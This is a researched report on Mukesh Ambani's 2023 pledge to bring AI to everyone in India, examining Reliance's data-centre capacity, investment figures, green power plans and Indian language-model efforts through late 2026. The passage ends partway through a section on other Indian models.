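# Mukesh Ambani's 2023 pledge to bring AI to everyone in India

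## What Ambani promised in August 2023

On 28 August 2023 Mukesh Ambani, chairman and managing director of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, told shareholders that the group's telecoms business, Jio, would bring artificial intelligence (AI) "to everyone, everywhere". He addressed the promise to "our countrymen" and also set out plans for AI models made for India and up to 2,000 megawatts of computing capacity to run AI. The official text is Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 28 August 2023* (2023).

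Reliance has businesses in oil and gas, chemicals, telecoms, retail, media and renewable energy. Ambani's father, Dhirubhai, founded it, and Mukesh joined the board in 1977, aged 20. Reliance's revenue in the financial year to March 2023 was about ₹9.75 trillion. The company launched Jio in 2016 and holds it through a subsidiary, Jio Platforms. By August 2023 Reliance counted more than 450 million Jio subscribers, in a country of 1.42 billion people.

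Ambani was speaking at Reliance's 46th annual general meeting (AGM), where management reports to shareholders. Reliance holds the meeting by video and webcasts it live, and Ambani uses it to announce news. In 2023 he also gave the launch date of a home-broadband service and said that the board had that day recommended his three children as directors. At the 2025 AGM he announced a plan to list Jio on the stock market. A speech there reaches investors, customers and officials, and the AI passage has something for each of them, opening with growth for Jio and closing with a promise to the nation.

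### The AI passage

Earlier in the speech, Ambani said Reliance already used AI, for example to manage its 5G network and improve customer service. The passage about the future is only about 240 words long, in a meeting that lasted almost three hours. He had just listed four areas of growth for Jio: mobile customers, homes, businesses and expansion abroad. He called AI the "fifth – and most exciting – frontier". He said it would change industries, economies and daily life "sooner than we think", and that India had to harness it to stay globally competitive.

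Reliance was adding staff and skills, he went on, to "swiftly assimilate the latest global innovations in AI", especially in generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. He then went beyond adopting others' advances and said that Jio Platforms "wants to lead the effort in developing India-specific AI models", along with applications, for citizens, businesses and government. Ambani did not define an India-specific model. It could be a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) that Jio trains from scratch on Indian languages, or a foreign model that Jio adapts, which is far cheaper and easier.

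"India has the scale. India has the data. India has the talent," Ambani said. He said the country still needed infrastructure that could handle the computation, and gave his only figure for AI: "we stand committed to create up to 2000 MW of AI-ready computing capacity". The size of a data centre is usually stated as the electrical power it can supply to its machines, measured in megawatts (MW); 2,000 MW is two gigawatts. Ambani said the capacity would be in both "Cloud" locations, meaning large central data centres, and "Edge" ones, meaning small sites close to users. He did not define "AI-ready". He added that Reliance would build sustainably and planned to move most of the energy use of its connectivity and digital services to green energy over the next five years.

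Ambani then said, "Seven years ago, Jio promised broadband connectivity to everyone, everywhere," and added, "We have delivered." He made the new promise in similar words, "Today Jio promises AI to everyone, everywhere," and ended the subject with "And we shall deliver."

Some live reports altered these sentences, but the news agency PTI quoted them as they appear in the official text. Rediff published PTI's story, *Jio promises AI to 'everyone, everywhere'* (2023), half an hour before the meeting closed. Ambani introduced the slogan "AI Everywhere for Everyone" a year after this speech.

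### Commitments, wishes and conditions

In this passage, only the statement about 2,000 MW and the promise to bring AI to everyone are worded as commitments. Leading in Indian models is expressed as a wish, so Jio could fall short of it without breaking a promise.

The 2,000 MW capacity commitment is weaker than it sounds. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a much smaller build would not strictly contradict it. The sentence opens with "As this sector expands", which makes construction depend on demand, and Ambani did not say how much demand would be enough. He gave no site, budget or completion date. The five-year period he mentioned two sentences later applies to green energy, so it does not set a 2028 deadline for the 2,000 MW.

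In the same speech, Ambani gave figures and dates for his energy plans. He committed ₹750 billion to a renewable-energy manufacturing complex, with a solar factory to start by the end of 2025 and a battery factory by 2026. He also set a target of 100 biogas plants in five years. He gave no such figures for AI, which suggests that the AI plan was still at an early stage, though he did not say so.

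Ambani's promise of AI for everyone has no conditions, but little in it can be tested. "Everyone" might mean Jio's subscribers or the whole population. He seems to have used the word loosely, because he counted broadband for everyone as delivered even though he had said earlier in the speech that 250 million Indians were still stuck with 2G phones and could not use digital services. He also did not say what sort of AI people would get, at what price or by when. A free chatbot for Jio customers would be enough on a generous reading, while a strict reading would require that any Indian can use an AI service in a language they speak, on whatever phone they own.

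### How the promise changed after 2023

At the next AGM, on 29 August 2024, Ambani recalled the "bold promise" of the year before and said Reliance was "on track" to fulfil it (Reliance Industries, *Chairman's Statement*, 2024). Reliance now aimed for the world's lowest cost of inference, the computing that a trained model does each time it answers a request. To reach people with cheap phones, Jio would keep the AI and the user's data in the cloud, so that the device needed little more than a connection.

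In August 2025 Ambani gave responsibility for the promise to a new, wholly owned Reliance subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence. It was to build data centres, manage partnerships with foreign technology companies, develop AI services and recruit researchers, according to the speech text in Storyboard18's *Jio IPO, Reliance–Google–Meta partnerships* (2025). Jio kept the slogan, which Ambani called "our motto" in Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement* (2025).

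Ambani attached a sum to the pledge on 19 February 2026, when he told the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi, that Jio and Reliance would together invest ₹10 trillion over seven years. FinTech BizNews published the complete text of his speech in *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026). Entrepreneur India's *India Cannot Afford to Rent Intelligence* (2026) put the sum at $109.8 billion, for AI and data infrastructure. Ambani did not say how much would go to data centres, models or services. He said Jio would cut the cost of "intelligence" as sharply as it had cut the cost of mobile data, and would build "sovereign compute infrastructure". Sovereign AI is AI that a country controls itself, but speakers differ on whether they mean the computers, the data or the models. Ambani applied the word to computers at the summit, and in 2025 he had used it for a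 venture that would run models from the American company Meta in India.

At the 49th AGM, on 19 June 2026, Ambani repeated his 2023 pledge almost word for word, with Reliance Intelligence in place of Jio. He also called for "AI self-sufficiency" as a national mission, alongside energy self-sufficiency. He announced that the board of Jio Platforms had that day approved the draft prospectus for its share listing. The official text is Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026).

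| Occasion | Who is to deliver | Ambani's words |
|---|---|---|
| AGM, August 2023 | Jio | "Today Jio promises AI to everyone, everywhere." |
| AGM, August 2024 | Jio | "to bring the benefits of AI to every Indian, everywhere" |
| AGM, August 2025 | Reliance Intelligence | "promises to deliver AI everywhere for every Indian" |
| Delhi summit, February 2026 | Jio | "We will deliver intelligence to every citizen, every sector of the economy" |
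| AGM, June 2026 | Reliance Intelligence | "Today, Reliance Intelligence promises AI to everyone, everywhere." |

Ambani told the 2026 meeting that Reliance Intelligence had begun with a vision and a set of partnerships and was now "entering the next phase – Execution". Nearly three years after the first promise, he still described delivery mainly as something to come, although Jio customers already had free access to a Google AI service. His son Akash Ambani, the managing director of Jio Platforms, spoke next and listed AI for everyone as one of five Jio commitments, so two companies in the group have now made the same pledge.

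Akash's part of the speech also comes closest to setting a deadline. He said Reliance Intelligence would make AI "dramatically more affordable for every Indian by the end of this decade". *Reliance Intelligence Building AI Services In 22 Indian Languages* (FinTech BizNews, 2026) prints the text quoted here, but runs his remarks together with his father's. The date is fixed, but "dramatically" is as hard to measure as "everyone".

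### Trust, jobs and risk

The 2023 speech does not mention AI safety, the risks of AI or its regulation. It mentions security and regulation only in connection with home networks and customers' payment data. The official text only summarizes the shareholder question session that followed, so someone may have raised the subject then.

In 2024 Ambani said that Reliance would host its AI models and services in India and comply fully with Indian data and privacy rules. In 2025 he said that the Meta venture would lower costs "while raising safety and trust", so that companies would move faster from trials to full use. He did not explain how the venture would improve safety, and he presented trust mainly as a way to speed up adoption.

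Ambani gave his fullest account of what could go wrong in his Delhi speech of February 2026. He asked whether AI would "concentrate power in the hands of a few" or spread opportunity. In the bad outcome he described, AI stays scarce and expensive, the rich countries of the "Global North" hold the computing power, and inequality widens between nations, within societies and across generations. He proposed cheap AI on Indian infrastructure, because "India cannot afford to rent intelligence." He made the same argument in his annual letter to shareholders of 27 May 2026, Reliance Industries' *Chairman and Managing Director's Statement*, writing that the power of AI should be "not concentrated, but democratised".

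This is a worry about who owns AI and who can afford it, and it supports the case for the business Reliance is building. Ambani did not address the obvious objection that a company with more than 500 million subscribers would itself be a concentration of power if it supplied much of India's AI. He also did not mention misuse, accidents or loss of control over AI systems. At the same summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned that deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) were destabilising open societies, and he called for watermarks, authenticity labels and global standards (Prime Minister's Office, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

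Ambani came closest to the subject in the third of his five "non-negotiable principles", which was that responsibility, security, data residency (keeping data inside the country) and trust would be core guarantees, "not afterthought". The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Mukesh Dhirubhai Ambani* (2026) confirms that he said this on stage. He named no test, standard or outside check to back the guarantees. Four months later, product demonstrations at the June AGM included some safeguards. An AI agent that can join phone calls would do so only with the customer's consent, and Jio's customer-service agent would log every action and ask for confirmation before any payment. These safeguards protect a user's privacy and money but have little bearing on wider harms.

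He has been more definite about jobs. "We will prove that AI does not take away jobs," he said in Delhi, as the fourth of his principles, and he predicted new high-skill work instead. In June he asked young engineers to build AI that creates employment. Reliance's own employment figures offer little evidence for his claim. Ambani told shareholders in 2024 that direct employment had dipped slightly because of newer, incentive-based ways of engaging workers, but that total employment had risen. In 2025 he said that AI and automation were the main reason employment worldwide was moving towards "flexibility". He put Reliance's workforce, including unconventional employment, at nearly 680,000 and expected it to pass one million within a few years. He did not say how many of those jobs AI would create or replace.

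## The 2,000 MW of computing capacity

Since 2023 Reliance and its partners have announced more than the 2,000 MW that Ambani offered, but they have opened very little of it. In late October 2026 the group was still completing its first 44 MW of new AI capacity, 2.2% of the pledged maximum, and expected to finish in early 2027. A joint venture one-third owned by Reliance also runs a 20 MW site in Chennai.

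### What the figure could mean

Besides running its computers, a data centre uses electricity for lighting and cooling, especially in a hot climate, and loses some in its power equipment. Engineers measure this overhead as the ratio of the power the whole site draws to the power that reaches the computers. At a ratio of 1.4, a plausible assumption for a large Indian site, a data centre drawing 2,000 MW has about 1,430 MW for computing. If the computers are to get 2,000 MW, the site needs 2,800 MW. The two readings of the 2,000 MW figure differ by about 570 MW of computing, nearly five times the first stage planned at Reliance's main site.

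Ambani's phrase "AI-ready computing capacity" suggests that the 2,000 MW refers only to power for the computers, which is how data-centre companies usually count capacity, but he did not say so. Reliance has not been much clearer since. Business Today's *Meta and Reliance partner to build AI enabled data centre in India* (2026) describes the 168 MW that Reliance is to build for Meta as capacity to run servers and AI workloads, which also suggests power for the computers alone.

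On either reading, 2,000 MW was a huge amount for India. The property consultancy JLL counted about 850 MW of operating capacity at the end of 2023, so Ambani was offering more than twice that amount. JLL's figure covers only colocation data centres, which rent space and power to other companies, and excludes those that companies run for themselves. The Indian government put national capacity at about 1,500 MW in 2025. The two counts are measured differently, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but 2,000 MW is well above both.

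### Cost and chips

Morgan Stanley estimated that Reliance might spend $12–15 billion on AI infrastructure, including a 1 GW data centre, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ambani May Line Up $12-15 Billion AI Bet at Reliance*. That is at most $12–15 million per megawatt, or $24–30 billion for 2,000 MW.

This is too little to include a full set of chips. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said in August 2025 that his company's products account for about $35 billion of the cost of each gigawatt of AI data centre. Two gigawatts would need $70 billion of them, which brings the total to roughly $94–100 billion. Chips and the equipment sold with them would make up about 70% of that, so Reliance's spending depends heavily on whether it or its customer buys them.

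The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), the type most used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GB300 system, which Reliance is installing, puts 72 GPUs in a rack that draws up to about 140 kilowatts, or just under 2 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 2,000 MW could run about a million GPUs if all of it reached the computers, or about 730,000 if that figure covered the whole site.

In June 2026, Ambani used a different unit, saying that 120 MW could support more than 200,000 "H100-equivalent" GPUs for inference, according to the speech text that FinTech BizNews published. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip, and a GB300 GPU does the work of several. At his ratio, 2,000 MW would support about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, which measure computing output rather than the number of chips.

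### The plans since 2023

Reliance was already entering the data-centre business when Ambani made the pledge. In July 2023 it had agreed to take a one-third stake in Digital Connexion, the Indian venture of the infrastructure companies Brookfield and Digital Realty. Digital Connexion opened its 20 MW Chennai site in January 2024, on a campus with room for 100 MW.

On 8 September 2023, eleven days after the speech, Nvidia announced a partnership with Reliance that also covered an Indian language model. Nvidia said the data centres would "eventually" reach 2,000 MW. It omitted Ambani's "up to" but, like him, gave no date.

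At the August 2024 AGM, Ambani named Jamnagar as a location. Data Center Dynamics' *Reliance Industries to build GW scale AI data center in Gujurat, India* reported that he planned "gigawatt-scale AI-ready data centers in Jamnagar". Jamnagar, on the coast of the western state of Gujarat, is the site of Reliance's giant oil refinery. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the project would reach 3 GW and be the largest data centre in the world. Reliance had not confirmed that figure, and Ambani did not use it when he described the project to shareholders in June 2026.

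In November 2025 Reliance became involved in two plans for the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, each for 1 GW. Jacob's *RIL to build 1 GW AI data centre in Andhra* described the first, Reliance's own, as a twin to the Jamnagar centre. Reliance had signed a memorandum of understanding with the state government, a statement of intent that normally binds neither side to build. Digital Connexion announced the other plan later that month and said it would invest $11 billion by 2030. That is $11 million per megawatt, which is close to the Morgan Stanley figure and likewise too low to cover the chips.

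The ₹10 trillion (about $110 billion) that Ambani announced in February 2026 would pay for 2,000 MW of capacity, including chips, with a little left over. Spread evenly over seven years, it comes to ₹1.43 trillion a year. Reliance's capital spending on all its businesses in the year to March 2026 was ₹1.44 trillion, according to the figure Ambani gave shareholders in June. To spend at that rate, the group would have to roughly double its total investment or cut heavily elsewhere.

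Capital spending had made no such jump by October. In Reliance Industries' *RIL Q1 FY2026* (2026), chief financial officer V Srikanth put the whole group's capital spending for April to June at close to ₹390 billion. Three months later he called it "almost flat". Spread evenly, the AI plan would require about ₹357 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the group's total for April to June. Reliance may intend to spend most of the money later. Srikanth also said that Jio's large network investments had scaled down, which frees some money for other projects, and that the group could bring in partners.

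The firmest contract is for a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar, which Reliance and Meta announced on 10 June 2026. Reliance is to deliver it within two years, with an option to expand, and Meta will lease capacity there, according to the joint statement in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). Reliance will design, build and operate the site and supply its power and network.

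Anshuman Thakur, head of strategy at Jio's telecoms company, told analysts in July that the 168 MW would arrive all at once and that Reliance was, for now, paying from its own balance sheet. He said the agreed completion date was commercially sensitive, but that the schedule was much faster than usual for Indian data centres. He also said the project belongs to Reliance's intelligence business and "is not from Jio".

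### The first 120 MW

At the June 2026 AGM, Ambani said Reliance would commission the first 120 MW of its own capacity at Jamnagar by the end of the year. That would be 6% of 2,000 MW. He also said the group was already bringing into service an initial fleet of GB300 GPUs equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s.

By 30 October, Reliance no longer expected to meet that date. When an analyst asked about investment in data centres, Srikanth said that 44 MW was in progress and would be finished in "the next four to six months", or between the end of February and the end of April 2027. He said "another 120-megawatt" was in the plan but "will take some time" (Reliance Industries, *Webcast & Transcript*, 2026).

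He did not name the site of the 44 MW or explain how it relates to the 120 MW promised in June. By Ambani's figures, 120 MW supports 200,000 H100-equivalents, so 75,000 would need about 45 MW, and the 44 MW therefore probably powers that initial GB300 fleet. Some of those GPUs may already be running, but on Srikanth's account the full 120 MW will not be ready by the end of December. The stock-exchange notices listed in Reliance Industries' *Corporate Announcements* (2026) for 30 October to 17 November concern results and investor meetings, and none reports a data centre entering service. That is weak evidence by itself, since Reliance might announce an opening some other way, but it fits the October timetable.

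The table gives the position at the end of October 2026.

| Project | Announced | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance's own capacity, Jamnagar | "Gigawatt-scale", first 120 MW by end of 2026 | 44 MW (probably here), due by April 2027 | None reported |
| Data centre for Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW by June 2028 | In development, building stage not disclosed | None |
| Digital Connexion, Chennai | 100 MW campus | Not confirmed | 20 MW |
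| Digital Connexion, Andhra Pradesh | 1,000 MW by 2030 | Not confirmed | None |
| Reliance's own plan, Andhra Pradesh | 1,000 MW | Not confirmed | None |

Ambani told shareholders in June that the AI infrastructure would "fully operationalise over the next couple of years". He did not say how many megawatts that meant, so this is not a deadline for the 2,000 MW either. He included small edge sites in the 2023 figure, but none of the projects in the table is one.

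### Whether the Meta site and the joint venture count

The Meta site counts under the wording of the pledge, because Ambani committed Reliance to "create" computing capacity without saying who would own or use the chips. But he offered that capacity to fill a gap in India's own infrastructure, while the joint statement describes the Meta site as serving "Meta's global infrastructure", including its core business and its AI computing needs.

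Indians who use Meta's apps might benefit, since some of their requests could run at Jamnagar, but an Indian start-up or hospital would have no right to use the machines that Meta leases. Reliance probably won't own those machines either. Srikanth said in October that for one "hyperscaler", a very large user of data centres, Reliance would provide the building, electricity and telecoms while the customer paid for the GPUs. He did not name the customer, but the description fits Meta. Under that arrangement, Reliance avoids the largest part of the cost but has no control over how the chips are used. It seems right to count the 168 MW as something Reliance is building in India but exclude it from the capacity available for the pledge.

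It is harder to decide whether Digital Connexion counts toward the pledge. It rents capacity to other companies, which can include Indian firms, but Reliance owns only a third of it, and work on its Chennai site, which opened in January 2024, must have begun before Ambani made the pledge. Counting only Reliance's share would add about 7 MW at Chennai and, if the venture builds there, 333 MW in Andhra Pradesh.

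The total depends on the counting rule but stays well below 2,000 MW. A strict count gives 44 MW under construction and nothing reported as complete. Adding all of the Chennai site and the Meta project gives 232 MW, just under 12% of the 2,000 MW. If "another 120-megawatt" refers to a separate project that goes ahead, the total rises to 352 MW, or less than 18%.

### Green power

In 2023, Ambani planned a partial move to green energy. In 2024, he said Reliance's green energy would power the Jamnagar site entirely, and in June 2026 he said all of that power would be solar and come from the group's own project in Kutch. Reliance is developing solar farms and batteries across 550,000 acres in Kutch, an arid district of Gujarat.

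The solar farms are late. *RIL Q2* (Chaliawala, 2025) reported that, as of October 2025, Reliance expected them to start generating in the first half of the 2026–27 financial year, which ended in September 2026. In July 2026 Karan Suri, a senior vice president in Reliance's energy business, said that installation would begin after the monsoon and that power would flow "this year". Asked in October whether installation had started, he answered, "I will not say that the first module has gone." He now expected the transmission connection in the first quarter of 2027.

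The first 44 MW of computing could therefore be ready before the solar power meant to run it, or at about the same time. Neither Suri nor Srikanth said what would power the machines in the meantime.

Installing enough solar panels for the first stage should not take long. Reliance's plan in Andhra Pradesh pairs a 1 GW data centre with 6 GW of solar, according to Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre*. The 6 GW is the panels' output in full sun. Panels produce far less on average and nothing at night, so a data centre that runs around the clock needs several times its own capacity in solar. By the same ratio, 120 MW of computing needs about 720 MW of panels, which would take about 13 days to install at the peak rate of 55 MW a day that Reliance is aiming for.

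The power line and the batteries are harder. The dedicated line from Kutch to Jamnagar was still under construction in June. Reliance had planned to open its battery factory in 2026, but in October Suri expected to start assembling battery packs in the first half of 2027 and making the cells in the second. Until then, Reliance would have to buy batteries elsewhere or use other power after dark.

Reliance is also due to supply Meta's site with renewable power. Meta is separately backing nearly 1 GW of renewable energy with two Indian companies, CleanMax and Fourth Partner Energy. That is far more than 168 MW of computing would draw at any moment, but the joint statement does not link those projects to the Jamnagar building.

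Once complete, the Kutch project should generate more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Ambani. A 2,000 MW load running continuously would use 17.5 billion, or 24.5 billion if the 2,000 MW covered only the computers and the whole site needed 2,800 MW. Kutch could therefore in principle power all the pledged capacity with between 44% and 61% of its output. But Suri said in July that the same electricity would also supply the Jamnagar refinery, the factories making solar and battery equipment, and a planned green fuels complex.

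## Indian models and the claim about data and talent

Reliance appears not to have released a language model of its own by early December 2026. Ambani said in 2023 that Jio wanted to lead in Indian models. Since then, Reliance has made deals to use Google's and Meta's models, while smaller Indian companies with government support have trained their own.

### Three ways to make an Indian model

The most demanding way to build a model is to train it from scratch. The developer starts with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, are random. The developer then feeds it text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. A large model needs trillions of tokens, thousands of GPUs running for weeks or months, and engineers who can keep the training stable. But the developer chooses the training data, owns the weights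 and needs no one else's licence.

The developer also chooses how to split text into tokens, which matters a lot for Indian languages. A model does roughly the same work for every token. A system designed around English may break a Tamil word into many tokens, so the same sentence takes more computation in Tamil. The Indian company Chariot Artificial Intelligence addressed this by mapping 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters. Indian text then needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's system, according to Free Press Journal's *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models* (2026). That removes up to 60% of the processing steps, a large saving for anyone who wants to offer cheap AI in Indian languages.

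It is much cheaper to adapt an open model, one whose weights the developer has published, by training it further on Indian text. The model already handles English and general knowledge, so the extra training takes far less data and computing. The Bengaluru start-up Sarvam did this in May 2025 with a model from the French company Mistral. Whoever adapts the model can run it on their own machines, where no foreign company can switch it off. But they usually can't inspect the original training data, must obey the licence, and fall behind if the original developer stops publishing new versions.

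A company can also skip training and build an Indian-language service on top of a closed foreign model, such as Google's Gemini. It needs only an interface, some local information and money to pay for usage, and could launch within weeks. But the foreign company still controls the model and its price, and can end the service. India has already seen the risk of such dependence in cloud computing. In *Building India's Data Centres*, Sen describes how Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, a large Indian oil refiner with Russian investors. Of the three arrangements, this one is closest to the renting of intelligence that Ambani warned against.

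### What Reliance has announced

The Nvidia partnership of September 2023 is the only project in which Reliance clearly set out to train a model from scratch. NVIDIA (2023) said the companies would develop "India's own foundation large language model trained on the nation's diverse languages". A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many uses. Nvidia was to provide access to its GH200 chips and to DGX Cloud, a service that rents out AI computing, and Jio was to manage the work. The companies gave no size or release date for the model.

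The language model does not seem to have been released. In October 2024 Reliance and Nvidia agreed on a data centre using Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to the Swiss business school IMD. When Ambani described Reliance Intelligence to shareholders in June 2026, he mentioned Nvidia as a partner and GPU supplier but did not mention the language model. The slow progress at Jamnagar can't fully explain the lack of a release, because DGX Cloud offered a way to start training before Reliance had its own data centre.

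The Meta venture relies on Meta's open Llama models. Ambani said in June that it would use them for Indian businesses, host them in India and let each customer move its model elsewhere. That gives Reliance and its customers a good deal of control over where the model runs and what they add to it, although Meta did the basic training.

Accounts differ on what Meta owns. The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet?* (2026) reported that Meta took about a third of Reliance Intelligence itself in December 2025, while Ambani calls the arrangement a joint venture. Reliance had told the stock exchanges in October 2025 that it was setting up a separate company, owned 70% by Reliance Intelligence and 30% by Meta. The Economist probably meant that 30% stake.

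Reliance distributes Google's AI as a finished product. The free service for Jio customers runs on Gemini, and Google keeps control of the model. This brings AI to many people quickly, but it fits poorly with Ambani's statement in June that India "should not be a mere consumer of AI created elsewhere".

JioBrain, which Jio launched in February 2024, is a set of tools for building and running AI rather than a model. TelecomTV's *Reliance Jio has AI on the brain* quotes Jio's own description, which is mostly about spotting network faults, forecasting and automation. Ambani told shareholders in 2024 that the tools would "span the entire AI life cycle". Jio uses JioBrain itself and also offers it to other telecoms operators and large businesses. Jio may well have trained many small models for tasks such as predicting faults in phone masts, but those would not be language models.

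The services that Reliance announced in June 2026 are the hardest to classify, because Reliance did not name the model underneath. They include JioBharatIQ, a general assistant, and others for small merchants, health, education and farming, and Reliance is designing them to work in 22 Indian languages. *Reliance AGM 2026* (Yadav, 2026) reported that they were still in development. According to the speech text that FinTech BizNews published, Jio is building AI "natively in Indian languages", unlike global companies that "build in English and translate later". "Natively" suggests training from scratch, but the word could also describe a Llama model trained on plenty of extra Indian text.

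| Project | Who trained the model | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia partnership | Reliance was to train it, with Nvidia's help | No release found |
| JioBrain | Not a language model | In use |
| Meta venture | Meta (Llama) | Venture formed, hosting described as a plan in June |
| Google partnership | Google (Gemini) | Available to Jio customers |
| Services in 22 languages | Not disclosed | In development in June, no launch found |

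Reliance may have models it has not shown. In Reliance Industries' *Chairman's Statement at 47th RIL AGM* (2024), Ambani said the group had filed patents on large language models. A patent application shows that someone did research, but not that a working model exists. Jio Platforms filed a draft prospectus in June 2026, and its summary lists "AI assistants" and an AI suite for businesses among the company's products but names no language model. A company selling shares has good reason to advertise a model if it has one. Still, the omission is only moderate evidence that Reliance has none, because the summary leaves out much of the full document and a model might belong to Reliance Intelligence instead of Jio.

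Analytics India Magazine's *Reliance Jio to Build Proprietary AI Models for India* reports that Reliance also paid $15 million in 2022 for 25% of Two Platforms, a Silicon Valley start-up. Two Platforms later released multilingual models called Sutra, but these are not Reliance's own models, since it bought only a quarter of the company.

### Whether Hanooman was Reliance's model

Some publications are probably wrong to credit Reliance with Hanooman, an Indian model that has been released. The confusion seems to go back to 27 December 2023, when Akash Ambani said at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay that Jio was working with the institute on a programme called "Bharat GPT". Inc42's *Reliance Jio Working With IIT-Bombay To Launch Bharat GPT* also quoted a person close to the company as saying that talks were at an early stage and the two sides had not reached an agreement.

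Two months later, a group called BharatGPT presented Hanooman. Free Press Journal's *What Is Mukesh Ambani's Reliance Backed ChatGPT 'Hanooman'?* said Reliance and leading engineering schools were backing the group. Vishnu Vardhan, the founder of SML India, which was developing the model, denied that Reliance Jio had backed it. He said SML had used internal funds and taken no outside investment, according to Prag News' *SML founder Vishnu Vardhan says Hanooman AI is not backed by Reliance*.

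SML then agreed to own Hanooman jointly with 3AI Holding, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, as Outlook Business reported in *Gen AI Platform Hanooman Enters Into Partnership With AI Investment Firm*. The two companies released it as an app and hoped for 200 million users in the first year.

Some sources have continued to credit Reliance with Hanooman by mistake. IMD lists the model's launch among Reliance's achievements for 2024, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Can Reliance Be the Backbone of India's AI Economy?* included Hanooman in a list of Reliance's products in 2025. Vardhan's account should count for more because he knew who had paid for his model. Reliance may have helped in some non-financial way, but there is good evidence only for Jio's discussions with IIT Bombay.

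### "India has the data"

India is often said to produce about 20% of the world's data but have only 1% to 3% of its data-centre capacity. This statistic seems to support Ambani's claim about data. Sen, who works at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, uses the 1% figure, which comes from dividing India's 1.2 GW in April 2025 by a world total of 114 GW. Three percent of that total would be 3.4 GW, more than twice the Indian government's count for 2025, so the 3% figure probably uses a smaller estimate of the world total.

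The origin of the 20% figure is unclear, as Sen cites sources for the two capacity figures but not for this one. It may have started as an estimate of traffic on phone networks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributed 8% of global data traffic to Jio's users, and The Economist puts Jio's share of the Indian mobile market at more than 45%. If other operators' customers use about as much data as Jio's, India accounts for a little under 18% of global traffic. That is close to its share of the world's population, so the 20% may only mean that Indians use their phones about as much as everyone else.

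Jio's traffic doesn't show how much data an AI model can learn from, though MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls it "a priceless training ground" for AI. Jio Platforms counts traffic as the bytes its network carries, which came to 241.4 billion gigabytes in the year to March 2026. If a million people stream the same cricket match, the network carries it a million times, but a model gains nothing from the extra copies. Much of what Indians watch and read also comes from abroad.

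Text takes up very little space by comparison. Meta trained Llama 3, which it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is some 60,000 gigabytes, an amount Jio's network carries in eight seconds. Carrying a large volume of data does not by itself give a phone company a large supply of training data.

Good text in Indian languages is scarce. *IndicLLMSuite* (Khan et al., 2024), produced with the research group AI4Bharat at IIT Madras, describes one of the largest open collections. It contains 251 billion tokens in 22 languages, including text machine-translated from English. Llama 3 was trained on about 60 times as much text. Developers have gathered more since 2024 and can mix in English text and computer code, so the shortage does not rule out an Indian model. But someone has to find, digitise or commission much of the text, especially in the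 smaller languages.

Jio can't fill the gap by reading its customers' traffic. Apps encrypt most of what they send, and Indian privacy law generally requires consent before a company processes personal data. The copyright owners of films and articles that cross the network keep their rights. Jio also carries 20 billion minutes of calls a day, but a customer who lets its planned call assistant transcribe a call has not agreed to let Jio use the transcript as training data.

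Reliance has a better claim to the data from its own businesses, such as customer-service conversations and retail records. Its media company, JioStar, has films and television in many Indian languages, which could be valuable for training speech systems if Reliance holds the necessary rights. Jio has been more cautious about data when addressing investors than Ambani was in 2023. In its full draft prospectus, Jio warns that AI models can give inaccurate results because of flaws in their training data, according to Outlook Money's *Straight Out of Science Fiction 5 Futuristic Risks Mentioned in Jio's DRHP*.

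### "India has the talent"

The claim about talent is well supported if it means people who can use AI at work. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* ranked India second to the United States for how common AI skills are among people in similar occupations, based on LinkedIn profiles. India also produced about 9% of the world's AI research publications in 2023, behind China and Europe.

Training a large model from scratch depends on a much smaller group of specialists, and many of India's have left. The American think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of leading researchers through papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Of those who earned their first degree in India, only about a fifth were working there in 2022, up from almost none in 2019. The Stanford report also found that more AI workers left India than moved there in 2024.

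Reliance must compete for the specialists who remain. A venture capitalist in Bangalore told The Economist in May 2026 that the group would struggle to attract top developers to its AI venture. The magazine added that the hierarchical management of refineries, shops and phone networks may not suit work that depends on scarce talent and a tolerance for failure. It pointed out that Reliance had been much better at opening stores than at making shopping apps. One anonymous investor's opinion is thin evidence, but Jio's draft prospectus also lists competition for AI staff as a risk, according to the investor website Multibagg AI.

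Ambani, by contrast, said in his Delhi speech of February 2026 that the biggest constraint in AI was "not talent or imagination" but scarce and expensive computing. In June he in effect replied to the venture capitalist, saying that many people had believed India could only import technology until Jio's engineers proved otherwise, and that Jio had built its own technology for 5G. He promised engineers who joined Reliance Intelligence "the scale, the resources, the freedom, and the responsibility" to work on important problems. The Pioneer's *Mukesh Ambani urges engineers to build Indian AI* (2026) also reported these words.

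Jio's record in 5G counts in Ambani's favour, because it shows that Reliance can hire good engineers and keep them working on a hard problem for years. But 5G equipment has to meet published international standards, so the engineers knew what they were aiming for. Model training involves more trial and error, and an expensive run may produce nothing useful. The group's research figures are also inconclusive. In 2024 Reliance had more than 1,000 scientists and researchers and spent ₹36 billion on research, but these figures covered every business from biofuels to telecoms, and most of its patent filings that year concerned energy and chemicals.

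### Other Indian models

Several Indian teams have publicly shown more progress than Reliance. Many have received help from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that supports model builders and offers researchers and start-ups cheap access to GPUs. Sen counted more than 34,000 GPUs on the mission's computing portal in May 2025.

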